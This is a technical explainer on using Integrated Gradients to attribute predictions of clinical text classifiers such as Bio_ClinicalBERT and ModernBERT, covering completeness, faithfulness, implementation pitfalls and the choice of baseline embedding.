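# Integrated Gradients on clinical language models: baselines, subword merging and negated phrases

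## Clinical text classifiers and what Integrated Gradients computes

Integrated Gradients explains a single output of a neural network by giving each part of the input an attribution score, which measures how much that part raised or lowered the output relative to a reference input, called the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on models for images, text and chemistry. Researchers now also apply it to models that read clinical notes, where the scores are harder to interpret because the notes contain many long technical terms and many findings that the writer mentions only to rule out.

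Take a one-line note on a chest X-ray:

> Small left pleural effusion, no pneumothorax.

A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. A pneumothorax is air in the same space, and it can collapse the lung. Suppose that a classifier reads the note and outputs a score for "pneumothorax present". The radiologist has ruled the condition out, so the score ought to be low. Even if it is, a clinician may want to know whether the classifier combined "no" with "pneumothorax" or reached the answer some other way, for instance because small effusions in its training data rarely came with a pneumothorax. (Both the note and the numbers that accompany it are fictitious.)

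### From a note to a probability

The classifier in this example is a fine-tuned clinical transformer. A transformer is a neural network that represents each piece of a text as a list of numbers and, at each layer, updates every list using the others. Clinical classifiers are mostly encoders, which are transformers that process a whole text at once and in both directions. Developers first pretrain the model to fill in hidden words across a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it for one task using labelled examples, such as X-ray reports that a radiologist has sorted by whether they describe a pneumothorax.

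Many of these models are based on BERT, an encoder that Google released in 2018. Alsentzer and colleagues, in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (2019), made Bio_ClinicalBERT by taking BioBERT, a version of BERT trained further on biomedical articles, and continuing its training on about 2 million notes from MIMIC-III, a database of de-identified hospital records. BioLinkBERT is a related model for biomedical literature. Zhou, Saha and colleagues, in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (2026), fine-tuned it to judge whether published clinical studies were methodologically rigorous, so their evidence concerns research papers rather than patient notes.

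ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT, accepts up to 8,192 tokens, while many older encoders accept only 512. Clinical notes often exceed the older limit, and if a model processes only part of a note, the explanation can cover only that part. There are at least two medical versions. Lee, Wu and Chiang (2025) trained Clinical ModernBERT on PubMed abstracts, hospital notes and medical codes with their descriptions. Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained BioClinical ModernBERT on 53.5 billion tokens, about a twentieth from 20 clinical datasets and the rest from biomedical articles.

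Applications of clinical text classifiers range from decision support to selecting patients for trials. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a ModernBERT model on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether a hospital stay would exceed the median length. In *Integrating Confidence, Difficulty, and Language Model Calibration for Better Explainability*, Popescu, Roitero and Della Mea (2026) studied a BERT model that has an accuracy of 0.990 in picking the underlying cause of death from the conditions on a death certificate.

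All of these models first split the text into tokens. The tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary, about 30,000 entries for BERT and 50,368 for ModernBERT, and it breaks any word outside that vocabulary into subword pieces. BERT's tokenizer puts "##" in front of a piece that continues a word. *Automated Extraction of Postoperative Cancer Recurrence and Metastasis From Computed Tomography* (Jo, Park and Sim, 2026) gives an example from a CT report in which "recurred" is split into "recurr" and "##ed". Whether "pneumothorax" stays whole depends on the model's vocabulary.

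The tokenizer also adds special tokens, which correspond to no word in the note:

- [CLS] stands at the start, and the classifier usually reads its answer from this position.
- [SEP] marks the end of a text, or the boundary between two texts.
- [PAD] fills a short text up to a common length, so that the model can process several texts together.
- [MASK] takes the place of a hidden word in pretraining. Researchers reuse it to blank out words when they test an explanation.

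The tokens come with an attention mask, which is a list with a 1 for each position the model should use and a 0 for each position it should ignore, normally the padding.

Next, the model looks up an embedding for every token, which is a list of numbers learned in training. The list has 768 entries in a BERT model of the standard size. Even if no word in the example note were split, its eight words and punctuation marks plus the opening and closing tokens would give 10 × 768 = 7,680 numbers. These numbers are the input x that Integrated Gradients works on. The method needs intermediate points, which exist between the embeddings of "no" and "small" but not between the words themselves. *Mitigating Text Dominance in Medical Vision–Language Learning*, a chest X-ray study, applied the method to the token embeddings of PubMedBERT, another biomedical encoder, to explain a prediction of pleural effusion.

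The embeddings pass through the layers of the network, and a final step turns the result into a logit, which can be any real number. For a yes-or-no question, the probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the logit. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of −4 gives about 0.018. A model with several classes produces one logit per class, and the softmax function converts them together into probabilities that add up to 1.

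### The formula

A natural first way to explain a model's output is to compute its gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes by a tiny amount. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a score for each number, much like coefficient times value in a linear model.

Gradients are a poor measure of word importance where the output saturates, or flattens. At a logit of 0, the probability changes by 0.25 per unit change in the logit. At −4, the rate is about 0.018, roughly 14 times smaller. A confident prediction therefore has small gradients for every word, including the words that made it confident. Saturation at the final step shrinks all the scores by the same factor without changing their order. Inside the network, however, some features can saturate while others do not, and then the order changes too.

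Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the failure with a function of one variable, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises by 1, and only x can have caused the increase. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so the plain gradient assigns x an attribution of 0.

Integrated Gradients collects gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the input. For the i-th input number the score is

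IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x0ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x0 + α(x − x0))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the chosen output of the model, x is the note's embeddings, and x0 is the baseline, a reference input that should carry no information. The first factor, xᵢ − x0ᵢ, is the difference between an input number and its counterpart in the baseline. Inside the integral, x0 + α(x − x0) is a point on the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the note (α = 1), and ∂F/∂xᵢ is the gradient at that point. The integral averages this gradient over the line, and the score is that average multiplied by xᵢ − x0ᵢ.

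For the saturating function, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the difference between the input and the baseline, which is 2, gives a score of 1, equal to the rise in the output.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum. Potts's lecture slides, *Analysis methods in NLP*, divide the computation into five steps: choose evenly spaced values of α, build the blended input for each, compute the gradient at each blend, average the gradients, and multiply by the difference from the baseline. For the token "no", this yields 768 scores, one per embedding entry, and their sum is the token's score.

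Sundararajan and colleagues derived the method from properties that they thought any attribution should have. One is sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature must receive a nonzero score. Another is implementation invariance, which means that two networks that give identical outputs on every input must receive identical scores, even if their internals differ. Many paths from baseline to input satisfy both properties, but only the straight line always gives equal scores to two features that play the same role in the model and have the same values.

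### Completeness and its limits

The scores for the whole input add up to exactly F(x) − F(x0), the model's output on the note minus its output on the baseline. This property is called completeness. If the classifier gives the example note a logit of −4 and the baseline a logit of −1, the scores add up to −3. A negative score marks a token that moved the output towards "no pneumothorax". A large gap between the computed total and F(x) − F(x0) means that the computer used too few points on the line, so completeness also provides a check on the calculation. The scores depend on the baseline because each one measures change from x0.

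Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. Both numbers are 0 in the baseline, and they are 1 and 3 in the input, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients assigns the entire rise to the first number, while the Shapley-Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost-sharing, assigns half to each. Both divisions satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them "somewhat subjective". They also state that their work does not address interactions between features, which matters for a note in which "no" negates "pneumothorax".

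A score also doesn't describe what would happen if someone altered the input slightly. For example, if F(x) = 3x − 2x², with baseline 0 and input 1, the output goes from 0 to 1, so x has a score of +1. But the curve is already falling at x = 1, so increasing x slightly would lower the output. If F(x) = x − x², the output is 0 at both ends, so the score is 0, even though the output at x = 1 is sensitive to x.

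Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such cases arise generally. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get on its own. For any class of models about as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a user who sees only the scores is not guaranteed to do better than random guessing about how the output responds to changes near the input.

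This is a worst-case result. It concerns whether one way of reading the scores works for every model in the class, and a particular classifier may behave much better. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight datasets of tables and images, so the problem is not confined to contrived functions, but none of those datasets consisted of text. They advise stating the question precisely and then querying the model itself. For example, to see how the classifier treats the example note without "no", one can delete the word and run the classifier again.

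### Faithfulness and plausibility

Clinical researchers still use Integrated Gradients. In a study published in September 2026, Jo and colleagues used 288,076 CT reports from 86,083 patients who had cancer surgery at a hospital in Seoul. They trained medical BERT models to label reports as positive, negative or uncertain for recurrence and for metastasis, and interpreted the predictions with Integrated Gradients. The model gave one report a probability of 0.90 for "uncertain" recurrence, and the phrase "cannot exclude" had the highest score in that report, 3.60. They concluded that the model had appropriately captured hedging language.

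Most radiologists would probably agree that "cannot exclude" is the phrase that matters in such a report. Their agreement would be evidence of plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either quality without the other, so sensible-looking scores on a single report do not show whether the model would have answered differently without the phrase.

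A clinician who reads the scores for the example note needs them to be both plausible and faithful. Suppose the display highlights "no pneumothorax" but the classifier relied on "small left pleural effusion". Because the explanation and the prediction both look right, the clinician comes to trust the classifier with negated findings. The next note may read "small left pleural effusion and pneumothorax", and the classifier may miss a collapsed lung. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who relies on a prediction of reoffending, and argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Faithful scores are also of little use if nobody can read them, because a clinician cannot tell from a column of numbers beside word fragments that the model has learned something medically absurd.

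Faithful explanations will sometimes look wrong because models are sometimes wrong, and hospitals most need to see these explanations. Expert opinion therefore cannot be the standard of faithfulness. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) used expert rationales for diagnoses of a primary cancer site. The researchers assumed that these rationales were highly plausible, but still tested separately whether they were faithful to the model. The framework for medical AI in *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) also calls for evaluating plausibility and faithfulness independently.

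An explanation of a model's answer can differ widely from what drove the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) examined the medical concepts that language models cited as reasons for their answers to clinical questions. Only 19.2% of the cited symptoms had driven the answer, and the figure for anatomical terms, the best of the reported categories, was 31.8%. A model can generate verbal explanations like these without any link to its own computation. Attribution scores have a better starting point because they come from the model's gradients.

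Satisfying sensitivity and implementation invariance does not guarantee that attributions are faithful to the model's behaviour, although Popescu and colleagues write that these properties "ensure" it. Integrated Gradients satisfies both, and the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues still applies to it. Since nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, researchers measure faithfulness through proxies, such as how much the output changes when they remove the highest-scoring words. Different proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking for which models, tasks and kinds of input an explanation is faithful enough to use.

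## Running the attribution: output, layer, special tokens and number of steps

A developer computing attribution scores for a note has to choose which output to explain, which layer to attribute it to, which tokens the note and the baseline share, and how many points to use on the line between them. Software libraries have defaults for most of these choices, but an unsuitable default seldom triggers an error.

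### Logit or probability

In the example, the logit scores add up to −3, because the logit falls from −1 on the baseline to −4 on the note. If the developer explains the probability instead, the scores add up to −0.251, because the probability falls from 0.269 to 0.018. If a second note contains much stronger evidence against a pneumothorax and gets a logit of −8, its logit scores add up to −7, but its probability scores add up to only −0.269, because the probability was already close to 0 at a logit of −4 and could barely fall further. Probability scores are compressed in the same way when the probability is close to 1.

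Compression also changes the balance between tokens. Between the baseline and the example note, the probability drops by 0.150 as the logit falls from −1 to −2, but by only 0.029 as it falls from −3 to −4. Two words with equal effects on the logit, one early on the line and one late, therefore get the same logit score, but their probability scores can differ by a factor of five.

Researchers disagree about whether to explain logits or probabilities. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, favour probabilities for Integrated Gradients. They object to logits in classifiers with one logit per class. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a word that raises the logits for "present" and "absent" by 2 each leaves the probability unchanged yet gets a score of +2 for "present". They also argue that saturation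 does less harm to Integrated Gradients than to plain gradients. However, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods of this kind performed better when they explained logits, though only in image models.

With two classes, subtracting one logit from the other answers the objection, because any shift common to both classes cancels. The difference is the logit of the probability, so the scores are not compressed as they would be if the probability were attributed directly. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) offers some support from Grad-CAM, an attribution method for images. It proved that a Grad-CAM explanation of a probability consists of differences between logit explanations, multiplied by the class probabilities. For two classes the multiplier is p(1 − p), or about 0.018 for the example note. The logit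 difference is therefore a sensible default for a two-class clinical model. A classifier with a single logit, like the one in the example, needs no subtraction.

The developer should also name the class to explain. PyHealth, a Python library for clinical prediction models, uses the predicted class if the user names none. With this default, when a two-class model predicts that a pneumothorax is "absent", a positive score marks evidence against the condition.

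### Attributing to embeddings

The tokenizer replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. These numbers are only labels, so the points between them have no meaning. PyHealth's documentation illustrates this with diagnosis codes. If number 245 stands for type 2 diabetes and the baseline is number 0, the point a quarter of the way from the baseline is 61.25, which has no entry in the embedding table. Rounding to 61 would select an unrelated code.

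One solution is to look up the note's word embeddings first and pass them to the model in place of the token numbers. Hugging Face's Transformers library has an argument for this, `inputs_embeds`. The developer writes a short function that takes embeddings and returns the chosen logit.

Captum, an open-source explanation library, also has a layer version of Integrated Gradients that accepts token IDs. It runs the model on the note and on the baseline, and records a chosen layer's output for each. At every step, it runs the model on the note's token IDs again but replaces the layer's output with a blend of the two recorded outputs. This also works for models that do not accept embeddings as input, but passing embeddings directly makes it easier to see what enters the model.

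The embedding layer in *modeling bert*, a source file for BERT, adds together embeddings for words, positions and token types, which distinguish a first text from a second. It then normalises the result and applies dropout, which randomly sets some numbers to 0 during training. If the developer passes word embeddings directly, the model adds the position embeddings itself at every step. They are the same for the note and the baseline, so they get no score, although they still influence the output. The layer version treats positions the same way if the developer selects the word embeddings as the layer. If the developer selects the whole embedding layer, the method blends the note and the baseline after normalisation, and the scores can differ. ModernBERT has no position embeddings in its embedding layer because it handles word order inside its attention layers.

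Positions can also receive their own scores. Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)*, a tutorial on question answering, does this by giving every baseline token position 0. In its example, the last word of the predicted answer ranks first for both word and position embeddings. Position scores could show a developer that a model relies on where a finding appears in a note. For a clinician asking about words, it is simpler to keep positions the same in the input and the baseline.

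The tutorial's section on deeper layers also contains a mistake that is easy to copy. It passes the output of the whole embedding layer through `inputs_embeds`, which expects only word embeddings. The model then adds position embeddings and normalises a second time, so the scores are for an input the model never gets in normal use.

### Special tokens and padding

The baseline should have the same [CLS], [SEP] and padding tokens as the note, in the same positions, and differ only in the text. *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a tutorial from the software company Seldon, explains that these tokens then score exactly zero because the integral runs from a value to itself. In the formula, the factor xᵢ − x0ᵢ is 0, so the gradient has no effect.

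Keeping [CLS] in the baseline loses nothing from the explanation. The [CLS] position gets its information about the note from the other tokens in later layers, and those tokens' scores reflect this. If the baseline had a different token in place of [CLS], part of the total of −3 could go to that position, which doesn't correspond to any word in the note.

Seldon's code keeps all special tokens, including [UNK], which stands for text the tokenizer cannot represent. In a clinical note, that text may be an unusual symbol in a measurement, and a guaranteed score of 0 would hide its effect. It is safer to explicitly list [CLS], [SEP] and padding as the tokens to keep.

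The note and the baseline also need the same attention mask. Some baselines fill the text positions with [PAD], and software that builds the mask from token IDs would give those positions a 0, which makes the model ignore them. They should have a 1, and only the note's original padding should have a 0.

### Notes longer than the input limit

Suppose a discharge summary has 1,300 tokens and the classifier accepts 512, including [CLS] and [SEP]. If the tokenizer truncates the summary, it keeps the first 510 tokens of text and drops the other 790. A diagnosis in the dropped text has no score, which is different from a score of 0, so a display should mark where the model's input ended.

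The developer can instead divide the summary into overlapping windows. Three windows of 510 tokens, with neighbors sharing 115 tokens, cover it exactly. The overlap makes a boundary less likely to separate "no" from the finding it negates. Each window has its own output and baseline output, so a word in an overlap gets two scores, which may differ.

How to combine the windows' scores depends on how the classifier combines their logits. If the logit for the whole summary is the average of the three window logits, the developer can add a token's scores from every window that contains it and divide by three. The results, summed over all tokens, then equal the average logit minus the average baseline logit. If the summary's logit is the highest of the three, only the scores from that window explain it.

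Some researchers shorten the text before passing it to the classifier. Fan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Prediction of Renal Tumor Malignancy From Radiology Reports*, used CT reports and other patient data to predict whether kidney tumours were malignant. A large language model first extracted the paragraph about the kidneys, and a BERT model processed only this extract. The attribution scores therefore cover only words in the extract and cannot show whether the large language model left out an important sentence.

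### The number of steps

At each step the computer runs the model once and computes its gradients once. The relative completeness error measures how far the resulting scores are from completeness:

error = |Σᵢ aᵢ − (F(x) − F(x0))| / |F(x) − F(x0)|

Here aᵢ is the score of token i. If the scores for the example note add up to −2.94 instead of −3, the error is 0.06/3, or 2%.

A simple function shows how the error shrinks as the number of steps, N, grows. For F(x) = x², with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the exact score is 1. The gradient at a point α on the line is 2α. Averaging it over the points 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1 gives a score of 1 + 1/N, so the error is 1/N.

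| Steps (N) | Computed score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.100 | 10% |
| 50 | 1.020 | 2% |
| 300 | 1.003 | 0.3% |

The result also depends on where the points are placed. Captum uses 50 steps by default and places them by the Gauss-Legendre rule, which spaces and weights the points unevenly, according to its *Integrated Gradients* documentation. For this function, that rule would give exactly 1 with a single point.

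Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), at the University of Padova and elsewhere, tested the number of steps on real text in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*. They used BERTAgent, a non-clinical model based on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. It scores "agency", meaning how strongly a text expresses goals and the pursuit of them. The test texts were tweets and sentences from film reviews and accounts of verbal aggression. The completeness error fell markedly between 50 and 300 steps and then levelled off, so the researchers settled on 300. Their longest texts had 64 tokens, however, and a clinical note of 500 tokens may need a different number.

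The ranking of the tokens seems to depend much less on the number of steps. The Padova group removed the highest-scoring words, or kept only those, and measured how the output changed; the results for 50, 100 and 300 steps were almost identical. Aghababaei (2025), in the master's thesis *Application of Integrated Gradients Explainability to Sociopsychological Semantic Markers*, infers that the ranking tends to stay stable even when the scores change in size. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) used RoBERTa on news texts to find words that an attacker had altered, and beyond 25 steps the quality of its ranking rose only from 0.644 to 0.645.

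On the shortest texts, Integrated Gradients took 0.45 seconds per text, and a variant, Sequential Integrated Gradients, took 4.66 seconds. The variant moves one token at a time from a mask embedding to its real embedding while holding the others fixed. It repeats the calculation for every token, so a 500-token note would need 500 calculations. The thesis reports these times for 50 steps, so 300 steps of ordinary Integrated Gradients might take about 2.7 seconds if the time grows in proportion to the number of steps.

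Other models have needed more steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 500 for three families of large language models and 1,000 for a fourth, Qwen, which converged more slowly. The number needed also varies between inputs to the same model. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 of its reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five. In *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) recommend setting the number separately for each text. Their related paper in Japanese, *Integrated Gradientsにおける理想の積分ステップ数はインスタンス毎に異なる*, found that common settings used more steps than necessary for over half of the texts and too few for some.

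Two medical studies from 2026 used relatively few steps. Fan and colleagues used 50 steps and explained the softmax probability. Zhou and colleagues used 30 steps on research papers that averaged about 400 tokens, because this was feasible on GPUs with 32 GB of memory. Neither article reports a completeness error, so readers cannot tell whether 30 or 50 steps were enough. Both studies used the scores largely to rank words, and the RoBERTa results suggest that few steps are enough for ranking. Showing clinicians the size of each score requires more precision. Limited memory does not have to prevent the use of more steps, because Captum can process them in smaller batches, though this takes longer.

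A small completeness error doesn't guarantee that every token's score is accurate. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proved that this error equals the numerical error in the total, but a score that is too high can offset one that is too low. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather models, therefore also compares the scores from m steps with those from 2m.

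The relative error also becomes unstable when F(x) and F(x0) are almost equal. A gap of 0.06 is 2% of a difference of 3, but 300% of a difference of 0.02. To summarise many inputs, *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses a pooled error, which in effect divides the sum of the gaps by the sum of the differences. For a single note, the developer can report the gap itself in logits. A reasonable procedure is to start with 50 steps and keep doubling the number until the error is below a chosen limit, such as 5%, and the individual scores have stopped changing.

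### Recognising a faulty set-up

Most mistakes produce scores that look normal, but some stop the program. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Bert classifier and integrated gradient using Captum*, a user passed token IDs to Captum's plain version of Integrated Gradients and got an error about an unused tensor, which means no gradient reached the input.

A completeness error that stays the same as the number of steps increases can mean that the integration path starts from a different input than the one used to compute F(x0). This can happen with Captum's layer version of Integrated Gradients, which keeps the note's token IDs at every step but computes F(x0) from the baseline's token IDs. RoBERTa derives positions from token IDs and gives all [PAD] tokens the same position. With a [PAD] baseline and word embeddings as the layer, the path therefore starts with the note's positions, while F(x0) uses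 the baseline's. Adding steps doesn't remove the resulting error, but explicitly passing the same positions and mask in both computations does.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Error about an unused tensor | The plain version received token numbers | Confirm that the input has a list of decimals for each token |
| The logit changes when the model receives embeddings | The model adds positions twice | Compare the logits from token numbers and from embeddings |
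| Scores differ between identical runs | Dropout is still active | Switch the model to evaluation mode and run it twice |
| [CLS], [SEP] or padding has a nonzero score | The baseline has other tokens there | Compare the two inputs position by position |
| The completeness error falls as steps increase | Too few steps | Double the steps and compare the scores |
| The completeness error stays the same | The mask or positions differ | Recompute F(x0) with the note's mask and positions |
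| Two very different notes have almost the same total | The probability is close to 0 or 1 | Repeat the calculation with logits |
| Most signs look reversed | The scores explain the other class | Compare the total with F(x) − F(x0) for the intended class |
| The end of the note has no scores | The tokenizer truncated the note | Compare the full token count with the model's limit |

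## Choosing the baseline input: padding, mask, zero or mean embedding

Every attribution score measures a change from the baseline, so a different baseline can give the same word in the same note a different score. A black image can serve as the baseline for an image model, but no equivalent for a clinical note is treated as blank by every model. Developers usually fill all the text positions with copies of a single vector and keep [CLS], [SEP] and the note's own padding unchanged. The four common choices for this vector are the padding embedding, the mask embedding, the zero vector and the mean embedding.

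| Baseline | Vector in every text position | What "absence" means |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 768 zeros | The words send no signal |
| Padding | The embedding of [PAD] | There is no text here |
| Mask | The embedding of [MASK] | There is a word here, but it is hidden |
| Mean | The average of many embeddings | There is a typical word here instead |

Absence is particularly hard to define in medicine. In a table of blood tests, a glucose value of 0 would describe a patient close to death, not a missing test. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) offers guidance on choosing baselines that make medical sense. Clinical notes pose a similar problem because leaving out a finding can also convey information. If an X-ray report never mentions a pneumothorax, a clinician usually infers that the radiologist saw none.

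There is no settled convention for choosing the baseline. Three recent studies applied Integrated Gradients to transformers for structured health records, which process sequences of medical codes instead of notes, and each used a different baseline. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) used zeros. *BiPETE* (2025), a model that predicts alcohol and substance use disorders, used padding tokens but kept each patient's original visit and date embeddings, which is similar to keeping word positions when working with notes. *Group-Sparse Manifold-Aware Integrated Gradients for Multimodal Transformers on EHR Trajectories* (Amirahmadi, Etminani and Ohlsson, 2026) used a mean embedding.

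### Zero embedding

A zero baseline is easy to build, and it works for models that have no [MASK] token. BERT still adds its position and token-type embeddings, so the input to its first layer is nonzero even though it contains no words.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, list zero vectors among the common reference values that lie outside a model's training distribution. They argue that when a researcher replaces a word with one of these values, the change in output reflects how the model extrapolates rather than what the word contributed.

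A zero baseline also causes a numerical problem with ModernBERT, which normalises each word embedding without first adding a position embedding. Normalisation removes differences in overall size, so the point halfway between zero and a word's embedding becomes almost the same vector as the full embedding. Most of the change in the output therefore happens close to the baseline, where evenly spaced points may miss it. Developers using this combination should watch the completeness error closely.

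### Padding embedding

A padding baseline is meant to represent an empty text. Zhou and colleagues chose it for their BioLinkBERT classifier because it has no semantic content but preserves the token structure. Papers disagree about whether the [PAD] vector is trained. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) calls it untrained and warns that it could happen to lie close to some words and far from others. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) suggests that pretraining or fine-tuning may update it.

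Training could adjust the [PAD] vector when a model looks it up as an input, but BERT's code in the Transformers library prevents this by registering [PAD] as the padding entry of its embedding table. According to PyTorch's documentation, such an entry gets no gradient from lookups and stays fixed. It starts as zeros in a new table, but it can hold other values.

Pretraining can still change the [PAD] vector through the model's output. To predict a hidden word, BERT compares its final vector with an entry for every token in the vocabulary. By default, these entries are the input embeddings themselves (`tie_word_embeddings` in Hugging Face's documentation). According to a forum thread, *BERT embeddings for padding token not 0?*, the two layers share the same memory, so changing one changes the other. Because [PAD] is never the right answer, pretraining keeps lowering its score, which changes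 its vector. In *Help understanding padding in language model learner*, a thread on the fast.ai forum, a user noticed that a padding row no longer held only zeros after language-model training.

Pretraining updates the [PAD] vector only as a wrong answer when the model guesses words, never as an input. Fine-tuning a classifier normally leaves the vector unchanged, because the classifier no longer guesses words. One exception is weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at each update. Comparing the vector before and after fine-tuning will show whether it changed.

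The attention mask needs to be 1 at the baseline's text positions, even when they hold [PAD]. If it were 0 along the whole path, the words could not influence [CLS] and would all get attribution scores of 0.

If the attention mask is 1 at the padding positions, the model attends to [PAD] vectors that were always masked out before. At each layer, a token gathers information from all visible positions using weights that add up to 1. In an empty text of 512 positions with the usual mask, [CLS] can draw only on itself and [SEP]. If the other 510 positions are visible and the weights are even, 99.6% of the information comes from [PAD] vectors. The model's output may then differ greatly from its output on an empty note. A developer can check this by running the classifier on [CLS] and [SEP] alone and comparing the two outputs. A large gap means that the padding baseline does not represent an empty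 text to this model.

### Mask embedding

The model has learned to process [MASK], unlike [PAD]. Enguehard argues that because [MASK] replaced random words in pretraining, its vector should ideally be about equally close to every word. In the example note, a mask baseline corresponds to knowing that the radiologist wrote eight words and punctuation marks, but not which ones.

The weakness of this argument is that the baseline contains far more masks than BERT's pretraining texts. Pretraining selects 15% of the tokens and replaces 80% of those with [MASK], so a 500-token text contains about 60 masks, while a baseline for the same text contains 500. Fine-tuning usually involves no masks, so the classifier has not been trained to give any particular output for them.

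Madsen and colleagues argue that replacing a token with a mask is a valid test only if the model has trained on inputs altered in the same way. Their own model, Steerling-8B, meets this condition because its training masks anything from none to all of a text, while BERT meets it only for light masking. Their argument concerns replacing tokens and comparing outputs, and they are critical of gradient methods in general, so it is not an endorsement of [MASK] for Integrated Gradients. It does suggest masking random words during fine-tuning, as was done in earlier work they cite. The hospital would then be explaining a slightly different classifier and would have to check its accuracy again.

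### Mean embedding

There are two ways to compute a mean embedding. Aghababaei and colleagues averaged all the entries in RoBERTa's embedding table, which gives rare and common words the same weight. Amirahmadi and colleagues averaged the inputs in their validation data, so common codes count for more. They wanted to keep the interpolated points close to typical sequences.

They tested the baseline on predicting new heart failure in MIMIC-IV, a hospital database, and early death in a second dataset, MDC. It did better in deletion tests, which remove or keep the highest-scoring tokens and measure how the output changes. They also varied the pace along the straight path for each input to concentrate the scores on fewer tokens, which lowered their measure of spread by 9–18%. The exact integral doesn't depend on the pace, so any effect on the scores must come from how the method samples or weights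 a limited number of points.

A mean embedding represents average content rather than absence, and in clinical text that content may include the words of interest. If "no" made up 4% of the tokens in a set of X-ray reports, its embedding would have a 4% weight in the mean over those reports. The score for "no" would then measure the difference between "no" and a baseline that already includes part of it. A mean over the whole vocabulary largely avoids this, but it gives thousands of rare word fragments the same weight as ordinary words.

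### A baseline output of 11.7%

The vectors also differ in the output they produce, F(x0), which determines what the scores add up to. Zhou and colleagues reported that their classifier gave the padding baseline an 11.7% probability of being "rigorous", whereas 41.5% of the 200 papers in their sample were rigorous.

Suppose the scores explain the model's output probability, which is 0.80 for a paper. The scores must add up to 0.683 if the baseline output is 0.117, but to 0.385 if it is 0.415, even though the model's prediction for the paper is the same in both cases.

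| Baseline output | Total for a paper at 0.80 | Total for a paper at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.117 (all [PAD]) | +0.683 | +0.183 |
| 0.415 (share of rigorous papers in the sample) | +0.385 | −0.115 |
| 0.500 (even odds) | +0.300 | −0.200 |
| 0.561 (share of rigorous papers in the full data) | +0.239 | −0.261 |

The paper at 0.30 shows the problem most clearly. The model classifies it as not rigorous at a threshold of 0.50, yet its attribution scores from the padding baseline have a positive total. A reader who sees mostly positive words would think that the model had found evidence of rigour. That is true relative to the padding baseline's output of 0.117, but few readers would have that starting point in mind. Explaining logits does not solve the problem, because the total still depends on the baseline. For the paper at 0.80, it would be 3.41 from the padding baseline and 1.73 from a baseline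 at 0.415.

Zhou and colleagues warn that their baseline may systematically inflate the scores of the words most associated with the positive class, such as "randomized" in a paper on a clinical trial. Most of the additional 0.298 might go to one word, or it might be spread so thinly over hundreds of tokens that their ranking stays the same. The study's deletion test used only this ranking, so it could not show whether the scores of positive words were too large.

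The paper's description of the method does not mention the attention mask. If the 11.7% came from a run in which the model ignored the padding, the integration path may have started from a different output.

The choice of a neutral baseline output is also debatable. Sinha Roy and Kundu note that Sundararajan and colleagues advised an output near zero. That makes sense for an image model that outputs a probability for each of many objects, because a black image should contain none of them. For a two-class model, however, a probability near zero is a confident "no", while a logit of zero means even odds. The 41.5% is not a natural reference point either, because Zhou and colleagues selected equal numbers of papers from each range of predicted probability.

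The right baseline depends on the question. Suppose that 3% of a hospital's X-ray reports describe a pneumothorax, which corresponds to a logit of about −3.5. The example note has a logit of −4. If the baseline has a logit of 0 (even odds), the note's scores add up to −4 and explain why the classifier rates a pneumothorax as unlikely. If the baseline has a logit of −3.5, they add up to −0.5 and explain why the classifier rates a pneumothorax as slightly less likely than in an average report. A clinician who wants to know whether the model handled "no pneumothorax" correctly is probably asking the first question.

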